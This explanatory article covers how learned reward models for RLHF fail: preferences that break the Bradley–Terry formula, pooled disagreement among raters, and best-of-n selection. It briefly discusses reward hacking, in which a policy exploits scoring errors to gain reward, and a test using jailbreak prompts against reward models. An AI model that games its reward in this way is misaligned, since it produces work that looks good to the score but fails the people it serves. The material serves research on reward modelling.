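# How Learned Reward Models Fail: Misspecified Preferences, Spurious Features, Distribution Shift and the Tests That Detect Them

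## What is a reward model, and what must hold for it to work?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then use its scores to train a language model, choose among its answers or filter its training data. OpenAI's InstructGPT popularised the method in 2022. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, call its recipe the canonical three steps: fine-tuning on human demonstrations, fitting a reward model to human comparisons, and running reinforcement learning against that reward model.

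A reward model's scores can differ from what people want. A response may score highly because it is long or sounds confident, and a language model trained to get high scores then becomes long-winded or overconfident. Such failures can arise at several points between the first comparison of responses and the finished model.

### Why developers learn preferences

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. The rules of the game determine the reward for a chess program, and the known answer determines it for a sum, but no such rule exists for a tactful letter or a clear explanation. People can easily judge which of two backflips is better, but would struggle to write an exact reward function for one, as the talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* points out. Lambert's textbook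 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Collecting the comparisons is slow and expensive. An annotator typically sees two responses and marks a preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction. This gives them a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The chosen response is only the one the annotator preferred. Both may be wrong, as Lambert points out, and a model can still learn from the pair. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000. Many teams avoid the expense by having a language model compare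 the responses or by downloading a reward model someone else trained.

### From pairs to a score

Developers use these scores to train sequence models, which produce a string of items one at a time, each with a probability that depends on the items before it. In a language model the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The quality of a response is harder to divide among its tokens, since one false line can spoil a proof, so the usual reward model scores only the finished text. Engineers build it from an existing language model. They feed the model the prompt and response together and take its hidden state at the last token, which is a list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. A small added layer, the scoring head, turns that list into one number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response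 y.

Lambert distinguishes the standard reward model from two other kinds. Outcome reward models estimate at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning. Both learn from correctness labels, while the standard reward model learns from comparisons.

No annotator ever writes down a value for r. Developers infer it from choices, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

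P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 0.73, so A should win about 73 out of 100 comparisons.

Training adjusts the model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. For each pair it lowers the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

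If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. As a correct gap widens, the loss falls more and more slowly, so pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently have little further influence on training.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to both leaves the probability and the loss unchanged. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because raters compare only responses to the same prompt. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon team's account of how it trained an open model, reports the scores one reward model gave to responses in three public preference datasets. The chosen responses averaged 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another, and the team warns against ranking the datasets by these averages because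 the scores have no common zero point. Yet its own training run subtracted points from over-long responses only when their raw score was positive, so whether a long response was penalized depended partly on where the zero fell.

The gap between two responses' rewards measures how reliably raters prefer one to the other, not how much better it is. If 99 raters in 100 prefer the version of an answer without a spelling mistake, the fitted gap is log 99, or about 4.6. If only 73 in 100 prefer a safe answer to one that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, because the rest miss the error, the gap is about 1.

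### From scores to behaviour

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the model in training is called the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers rarely let it chase the score alone. They start from a competent model, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, the aim is to maximise

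average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely gives. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat. Lambert's reason for this penalty is that a model that learns too much from one reward gets worse elsewhere, a problem known as overoptimisation.

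This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few steps. Divide the objective by β and move the reward inside the logarithm. What is left to minimise is the KL divergence between the policy and a new distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is that new distribution:

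π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) simply makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by the exponential of its score over β. A constant added to every score for a prompt multiplies every term equally and cancels in Z(x), so it has no effect here either. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, turns this solution round to train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.)

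If the reference model gives the two responses with scores 2 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each, and β is 0.5, their multipliers are e⁴ (about 54.6) and e² (about 7.4). After rescaling, the better response has a probability of 0.88. Raising that probability to 1 would increase the average score from 1.88 to 2, but the KL penalty would increase by more, so the objective would fall from 1.72 to 1.65.

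The size of the gap therefore matters as well as the order. The same calculation with other gaps shows that a reward model can rank the right response first every time and still change the policy far too much or barely at all.

| Score gap | Predicted chance that a rater prefers the better response | Loss when the rater does | Policy's probability of the better response (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
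| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.998 |

Reward scores can also steer a model's output without training the policy. In best-of-n, developers draw n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a language model wrote 16 stories for each of about a hundred premises and a reward model picked one story per premise. This selection also moves the output away from the reference model, by log n − (n − 1)/n nats on the usual formula, or 1.8 nats for 16 draws. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports tests with up to 405 draws, about 5 nats. Each further nat requires far more computation than the last, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy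 typically levels off at several hundred draws.

Data filtering applies the same selection earlier, to the training data. For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta sampled several responses per prompt, kept those that the reward model scored highest and trained on them, over six rounds. Lambert and Timbers note that the recipe used the reward model only for filtering and involved no online reinforcement learning.

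### Reward models in 2026

Learned reward models are now used alongside other kinds of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives to RLHF, verifiable rewards and rubrics. In mathematics and coding, verifiable rewards come from a deterministic check, such as comparison with a known solution. Rubrics are lists of explicit criteria that a language model grades one by one. Verifiable rewards became central to training with DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Reward models are still used where no deterministic check exists.

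Chang and colleagues at Amazon trained their model in eight stages and put the learned reward model last, after mathematics, coding, instruction following and tool use, because they judged its score the easiest to game and wanted to expose the policy to it as briefly as possible. They used a public reward model and 75,815 prompts. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 83 to 89 per cent on hard prompts and from 39 to 53 per cent on creative writing, while the other benchmarks they monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. A language model judged Arena-Hard, so the gain partly reflects agreement between the reward model and the judge. Trials with other prompts went worse. With a more varied set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined, and the team found that the reward model could not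 reliably detect whether a response had met a complex set of constraints.

### The chain of assumptions

For a high score to mean a good response, five things must hold.

Human choices must follow the formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that practice violates two of its requirements, that preferences depend only on score differences and that they are transitive. The formula requires more than a consistent order. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, each score gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A must beat C 88 per cent of the time. The usual justification for using a single score is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, which shows that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms acts as if maximising one utility function. According to *Lecture 8*, from the course that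 accompanies Lambert's book, essentially none of those axioms holds in RLHF, since preferences drift during labelling and depend on context and framing.

Raters must share one standard. A 73–27 split between two responses may mean that every rater wavers, or that 73 per cent firmly prefer one response and 27 per cent firmly prefer the other. Once developers pool the labels, the two cases look the same and produce the same score gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a reward model can predict held-out preferences accurately overall and still fail systematically for a minority of raters.

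Raters must also judge correctly. A label records what someone approved of after reading, perhaps in a hurry, and the reward model is trained as if that approval were correct. If raters reliably favour flattery, a reward model that fits their labels perfectly will reward flattery.

Fourth, the learned function must generalize to new text, because any set of preference pairs covers only a tiny part of what a language model might write. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* states that a low average error on the training distribution guarantees accuracy only where that distribution has plenty of examples.

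Finally, optimisation must not exploit the errors that remain. This is a separate condition because errors that would be harmless on average become harmful when responses are selected for high scores. If sixteen responses are equally good and their scores differ only through random, normally distributed error, best-of-16 sampling keeps the one with the largest error in its favour. On average, that response's score overstates its quality by about 1.8 standard deviations of the error. Training a policy also favours such errors, over many thousands of updates, and can move the policy towards kinds of text that the raters never saw. Gaining score by exploiting these errors is called reward hacking.

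Silviu Pitis (2023) made an early attempt to classify these failures in *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models*, a workshop paper presented as preliminary. Pitis observes that practitioners often assume a particular reward model without considering its potential shortcomings, which he groups into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralisation. Judging by their names, these categories correspond to the first, second and fourth links of the chain. Reward hacking often begins where misgeneralisation has left a score too high. Raters' mistakes are harder to classify. They could count as misspecification, since the formula assumes that people choose the better response apart from random noise, but Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) put problems with human feedback in a separate category in their wider survey, *Open Problems and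 Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

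## What does a reward model learn when human choices do not fit the assumed formula?

Developers fit the Bradley–Terry formula to their data whether or not people choose in the way it assumes. The formula assumes that every response has a single score and that choices are transitive, so people who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. It also assumes that the choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores, regardless of what other responses are available, and that the noise in people's choices has the same scale for every comparison. If any of these assumptions is false, training still produces a score for every response, but the gaps between scores no longer match how often people prefer one response to another.

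### When a single score can exist

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out three grades of transitivity for choices that involve chance. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, weak transitivity means that A beats C at least half the time. Moderate transitivity means that A's win rate against C is at least the lower of the other two win rates, and strong transitivity means that it is at least the higher. Bradley–Terry implies strong transitivity and also determines A's exact win rate against C from the other two.

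*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test of whether any score can reproduce a set of preferences under Bradley–Terry. The test converts each preference rate p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which under Bradley–Terry equals the gap between the two options' scores. Such a score exists if and only if these log odds add up to zero around every loop, such as from A to B to C and back to A.

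Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach a related condition by considering how the preference pairs were made. If a developer draws the chosen response from one source, such as a strong model, and independently draws the rejected response from another, such as a weak model, then a score that fits the formula always exists. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the first source and its probability under the second. Some developers instead make the chosen response by editing the rejected one. The two responses are then no longer independent, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a sign that the formula may not fit.

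### The closest wrong model

Pukdee and colleagues also prove what training finds when no score fits. Write p for the true rate at which people prefer the first response of a pair, and q for the rate the reward model predicts. The average training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average over pairs of

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Given enough data, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences, as measured by the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more in this average, so their frequency affects which model is closest.

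When preferences form a cycle, the scores that fit best depend on how often each pair is compared. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. The log odds of the three preferences are about 0.85 each and add up to 2.54, but score differences around a loop must add up to zero, so no set of scores can fit all three exactly.

| Mix of comparisons | Predicted: A beats B (true 70%) | Predicted: B beats C (true 70%) | Predicted: A beats C (true 30%) |
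|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A–C makes up a tenth, the others 45% each | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| A–C never compared | 70% | 70% | 84% |

If the three pairs are sampled equally, the model gives all three responses the same score and predicts that each response in a pair wins half the time. If the data contain no A–C comparisons, the model fits the data perfectly, scoring A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C. Together these gaps imply that A beats C 84 per cent of the time, but A actually loses 70 per cent of the time. Testing on held-out A–B and B–C pairs would not reveal this error.

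Real preference datasets rarely repeat a pair, so the weights apply to kinds of comparison rather than to individual pairs. If a dataset often compares brief answers with detailed ones, and detailed answers with exhaustive ones, but rarely brief with exhaustive, the model's prediction for the last kind comes largely from adding the reward differences for the other two.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic preferences, altered so that no score could fit them while the closest Bradley–Terry model stayed the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about as close to that model as scores learned from unaltered preferences. But the predicted preference rates were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data. According to the theory, the difference comes from the formula itself, so no amount of data would remove it.

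The fit can go wrong even when the preferences contain no cycle. Xing constructs a case in which A is truly best, then B, then C. At one setting, raters prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent and B to C 88 per cent, so the majority ranks every pair correctly. Yet if the data contain each pair equally often, the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B's wide margin over C raises its score above A's, because A beats C only narrowly. Best-of-n sampling with this reward model would always pick B over A.

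### Noise that varies from pair to pair

In Xing's example, the raters pay uneven attention and are ten times as sensitive to the difference between B and C as to the difference between A and C. In this model of choice, the log odds of choosing one response over another equal the true gap between them multiplied by the raters' sensitivity to it, plus any default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first response.

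Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 2, but raters are half as sensitive to it as the formula assumes. The log odds that they pick the better response are then 1, so they pick it 73 per cent of the time instead of 88, and the reward model learns a gap of 1. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability and β is 0.5, the trained policy gives the better response with probability 0.88, compared with 0.98 if the reward model had learned the true gap.

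If raters were half as sensitive to every difference as the formula assumes, all the scores would shrink by half but keep their order, and halving β would restore the intended policy exactly. No such adjustment works when sensitivity differs between pairs. When raters split evenly between two responses, the reward model learns a gap of zero, whether the responses are equally good or one contains a serious error that few raters notice. Xing proves that the true gap cannot be separated from the raters' sensitivity and defaults using choices alone, because many combinations of the three produce identical data. A larger network does not solve this problem. Extra labels help when the sensitivity is known and not zero, but for small gaps, halving the sensitivity roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to establish which response is better.

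Human labels contain a lot of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, participants judged 75 pairs of responses a second time and preferred the same response in 68 per cent of cases. That rate would be expected if each person picked their favourite 80 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Agreement was 73.9 per cent where the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6 per cent where it had been "slightly better". This pattern is consistent with Bradley–Terry, which also predicts less consistent choices between closer responses. But it shows that the strength of a preference carries information, which most developers discard. The researchers used only the "much better" pairs to test models.

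### Irrelevant alternatives

When people choose among more than two responses, the usual extension of Bradley–Terry makes the probability of choosing a response proportional to the exponential of its score. The ratio of any two responses' probabilities therefore doesn't depend on which other responses are available. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

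*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows why the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails for text. Suppose people are asked to name their favourite pet and split evenly between "dog" and "cat". If "feline" is added as a third option and all three words have equal scores, the formula predicts that each gets a third of the choices, so the share for dogs falls from a half to a third. In reality, the cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline", and dogs would keep their half.

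The same arithmetic can reverse a reward model's ranking. Suppose 60 per cent of people want one kind of answer and 40 per cent want another, and each person chooses from a list with two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. If the majority splits evenly, each popular answer gets 30 per cent of the choices and the other answer gets 40. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the less popular kind 0.29 higher, whereas one fitted to pairs with one answer of each kind would score the popular kind 0.41 higher.

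Xu, Dong and colleagues tested this with a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using a single prompt about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote terse answers and GPT-4 wrote fuller ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and was asked to choose an informative answer in 70 per cent of cases and a concise one in the rest. When trained on pairs of answers, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70 per cent of test cases, but when trained on lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did so in fewer than half. Better starting models can make the problem worse, because they fill the lists with good answers that are nearly equivalent. In the simplified setting of their proof, if each list has four answers and the starting model writes the more popular kind of answer 80 per cent of the time, the trained policy writes only the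 less popular kind unless at least 66 per cent of people prefer the more popular one.

The standard pipeline mostly avoids this failure because it trains on pairs. Splitting longer rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, preserves the 60–40 preference in each pair. DPO has the same failure when trained on longer rankings.

Even when the data are pairwise comparisons, though, other responses can affect how two responses are ranked. In Xing's example, the fit ranks A above B without C, but ranks B first when C is included. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports the same kind of reversal in a trained policy. In a simulation with two options, RLHF gave almost all the probability to the one the majority preferred. After the experimenters added a third option, it gave almost all the probability to the other original option.

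### Sequences of actions

Bradley–Terry needs something to score, and for a game-playing program or a robot that is usually a segment, a short stretch of behaviour. The common approach gives every step a reward, adds up the rewards in each segment and puts the two totals into the formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also look at where a segment starts and ends. They propose to score it by its regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible play. If actions have predictable effects,

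regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that an agent could still collect from that position.

Suppose each step a person takes has a reward of −1, whether it is towards a goal or away from it. One segment takes two steps towards the goal and another takes two steps away. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first segment has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because it wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret version of the formula therefore predicts that people will prefer the first 98 per cent of the time. In another example, one car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The summed reward is higher for the first car, since only the second has received a penalty so far.

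To see which model fits real choices, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Predicting every choice at 50 per cent would give an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. The two models typically gave people's actual choices probabilities of about 54 and 57 per cent, so the regret model did better but left most of the variation unexplained. The regret model also led to better policies. It assumes that raters can recognise good play, and Knox and colleagues deliberately designed the game to make this hard.

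Summed reward has another weakness when tasks can vary in length. Adding a constant to the reward is harmless for single responses, where it cancels, but adding one to every step can change which policy is best. For example, adding 2 to every step's reward leaves the difference between two segments of equal length unchanged, so preferences between such segments cannot be used to tell whether the reward per step is −1 or +1. If the learned reward is +1 per step, the best policy is never to reach the goal, because reaching it ends the task.

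A learned reward can also treat what leads to good things as good in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a simple setting in which even a slight error of this kind produces very poor behaviour. The failure requires valuable states that are hard to revisit and intermediate states, which can lead to them, that are easy to revisit. A policy rewarded for reaching the intermediate states can then return to them repeatedly without ever going on to the valuable ones.

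Luck can also distort preference labels. In Pitis's poker example, one player holds a pair of aces, the best starting hand, and the other holds a seven and a two, one of the worst. Both bet heavily before the shared cards appear, and the seven and two win. A rater who judges by outcome prefers the second player's play. If that hand wins one time in eight and each player stakes $100, the second player loses $75 on average. Over many deals, the losses would outnumber the lucky wins and correct the label, but a preference dataset may contain a given decision only once. Pitis raises the same question about language models that use tools, where a reckless action sometimes produces the right answer.

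The general form of regret removes the effect of luck by comparing the average results of actions. Raters may not do the same. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, and that training and interface design influence which one they judge.

The choice between summed reward and regret makes no difference when raters compare single replies to a prompt. Both replies start from the same prompt and end the task, so the two formulas agree if actions have predictable effects. The choice matters for agents because raters may see only part of a long task.

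### How often real choices break the formula

Psychologists and economists have found intransitive human choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in experiments since at least 1969. Language-model data suggest that the effect is real but small in aggregate. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. Cycles accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds, compared with about 2.5 per cent expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). Describing each model by a single best-fitting score lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise. However, the votes pool many prompts and people, which can itself create cycles or average them away. They also rank whole models, whereas a reward model ranks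 responses to one prompt.

More direct counts of intransitive preferences exist for AI judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two older OpenAI models compare responses from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive for 4.0 per cent of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and for 8.5 per cent when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the figure stayed between 20.9 and 22.9 per cent. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices were not much more consistent than chance. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions left no cycles among 20 models. Rewording the prompt does not seem to solve the problem, as *ELSPR* (2025) reports only limited improvement from six different prompt templates.

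Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether inconsistent choices are just noise around a single ranking. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and whom a runaway car should hit. They repeated each comparison with different wordings and in both orders, then measured how far the choices departed from strong transitivity. In every task and for every model, the departures were larger than any single ranking with independent noise could explain. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

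Chawla and colleagues argue that each model mixes several consistent rankings, much as a group of voters can produce a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. A mixture often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, their method found effectively one ranking, so mixing cannot explain every violation. Disagreement among human raters can also produce cycles in their combined choices.

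### Keeping the formula or replacing it

Practitioners know that the formula is wrong and mostly keep it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of open reward models, describes Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation to noisy and partly intransitive preferences. Its pipeline looks for contradictory labels and corrects them or gives them less weight. This makes sense if the intransitive preferences are mistakes, but if they are real, the pipeline is editing the data to fit the formula.

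Another defence is that many uses of a reward model only require it to rank responses in the right order. Best-of-n and data filtering ignore the size of the gaps between rewards, and Pukdee and colleagues define a reward model's accuracy by order alone. They note that two responses stay in the right order as long as the error in their gap is smaller than the true gap. This defence works for uniformly insensitive raters and many mild misfits, but not for Xing's example, where the learned order is wrong, or for RLHF, where the gaps determine how far the policy moves.

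Developers can also change how the fit weights its data. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) fits scores directly to the log odds and gives every pair equal weight. In the 70 per cent cycle, this produces three equal scores even if some pairs appear more often than others, as long as each pair appears often enough to estimate its preference rate. The method suits a leaderboard of a few dozen models better than a dataset in which almost every response is new.

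The more radical option is to give up the single score. A general preference model compares two responses directly and predicts which one people will prefer, so it can represent a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested one on cycles built from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses on four criteria, including honesty and helpfulness. Each comparison in a cycle used a different criterion, so A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on a third criterion. Any single score must get at least one pair in such a cycle wrong. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates the cyclic part of preferences from the transitive part, and reports that a general preference model with only two dimensions failed to learn the cycles. Both experiments used constructed cycles, so they show that these models can represent intransitive preferences, but not that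 ordinary preference data contain enough of them to justify the change.

Without a score, developers also need a new goal for training. Nash learning from human feedback, which Raheja and Pochhi describe in their survey, treats training as a game between two policies and looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. In the 70 per cent cycle, that policy gives A, B and C each a third of the time. In Xing's example, it always gives A, which beats both of the others, so it avoids the error that Bradley–Terry makes. *Jackpot!* uses a closely related method from voting theory, and its policy kept choosing the majority's option after the third option appeared.

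Scoring 16 responses takes 16 runs of a reward model, while comparing every pair with a general preference model takes 120. The general preference model also doesn't give each response a score that can be averaged, compared with a threshold or tracked during training. However flexible it is, it still learns only what people chose. Xing points out that it can reproduce their choices exactly without recovering the judgement they would have made with full attention.

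## What does a reward model learn when raters want different things?

Raters can all follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and still disagree, because each has different scores in mind. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but does not reach the reward model. Examples are the rater's income, expertise or reason for asking, which do not appear in the prompt or response.

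Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices gives lower scores to answers that mention the grant. As a result, most users get slightly better answers, but poorer students miss information they need to work out how to pay for college.

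### How pooling loses the strength of a preference

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of utility (personal benefit), and the other 40 per cent prefer B by 10 units. If raters always pick the response they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons and the reward model scores it higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1, or 3.4 units.

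Noise in people's choices can reduce this error, because people choose less consistently when they care less. If each rater follows Bradley–Terry with their own utilities, the 60 per cent who prefer A pick it only 73 per cent of the time, while the rest almost always pick B. A then wins 44 per cent of comparisons, and B's learned score is 0.25 higher. The correction is limited because raters cannot pick B more than 100 per cent of the time, however strongly they prefer it. If the group that prefers A grows to 75 per cent, A wins 55 per cent of comparisons and its learned score is 0.19 higher, although B is still better by 1.75 units on average.

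These sums treat a unit of utility as worth the same to everyone, which no set of choices can establish.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the chance that a random rater prefers it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score, and a dataset that samples every pair equally often. In Xing's example, B outscored A even though most raters preferred A, because B won 64 per cent of its comparisons on average and A won 60 per cent.

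The same reversal can happen when every rater has a firm and consistent ranking. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| What the 60 per cent report | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Borda count of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their true ranking: A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| A false ranking: A, C, B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

When all raters answer honestly, B gets the highest score, even though 60 per cent of them prefer A to both B and C. Comparisons with C raise B's score because every rater prefers B to C. The majority can give A the highest score by claiming to prefer C to B, so raters who understand how the scores are calculated have a reason to lie.

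The Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. Each rater in effect scores a response by the share of responses they consider worse, so a response that one person urgently needs counts no more than one that another person slightly prefers to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can be a safeguard, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the Borda count and average utility rank responses in the same order when raters differ only by random variation of the same kind for every response. The rankings differ when some responses divide people much more than others, as in the Pell Grant example.

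Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank options correctly by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for rankings by average reward. It also argues that average reward across user types is the best target for a single policy, but developers who pool anonymous labels lack the information to pursue it.

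### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility can be lost when users want different things. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy that the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users can end up with half the average utility they could have had. In their model, utilities range from 0 to 1, and each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with that user's utilities multiplied by a constant k. If people prefer the best possible response to the worst 99 per cent of the time, k is about 4.6.

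When each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is 2.34 when k is 4.6. The proof imagines a small minority who gain a full unit from one particular response and nothing from any other. Everyone else gains a tiny amount from every response except that one. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every pair of responses splits raters evenly. The data then contain no clue to which response the minority needs, although its average utility is up to 2.34 times that of any other.

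Nash learning, the game-based alternative to a single score, meets this bound exactly, whatever the mix of users and comparisons. RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees. If there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, their distortion is at most the square of the bound, or about 5.5 when k is 4.6. If the policy must stay close to the reference model, their distortion can grow exponentially with k, and it has no upper limit when the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently.

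The exponential case involves three responses. Most comparisons pit A or B against C, which usually wins. Because a tiny minority of raters loves B, it beats C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher score even though A has far higher average utility. The reference model almost never produces C, so a policy that must stay close to it is left with A and B, and training favors B. This example works only if the mix of responses in the comparisons differs greatly from the reference model's output. Developers often draw both responses from the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of RLHF can be in that case.

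### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response instead of one. One version predicts a mean m and a standard deviation s, and gives the chance that a rater prefers A to B as

Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each score on a fixed list. In both, the spread represents conflict among the labels, so it need not shrink to zero as the data grow.

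They tested both on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. For half of its response pairs, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half, the more harmless one. A reward model trained on all the pairs is not given the instruction behind each label. They then collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

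| Reward model | Labels used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by a pessimistic score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

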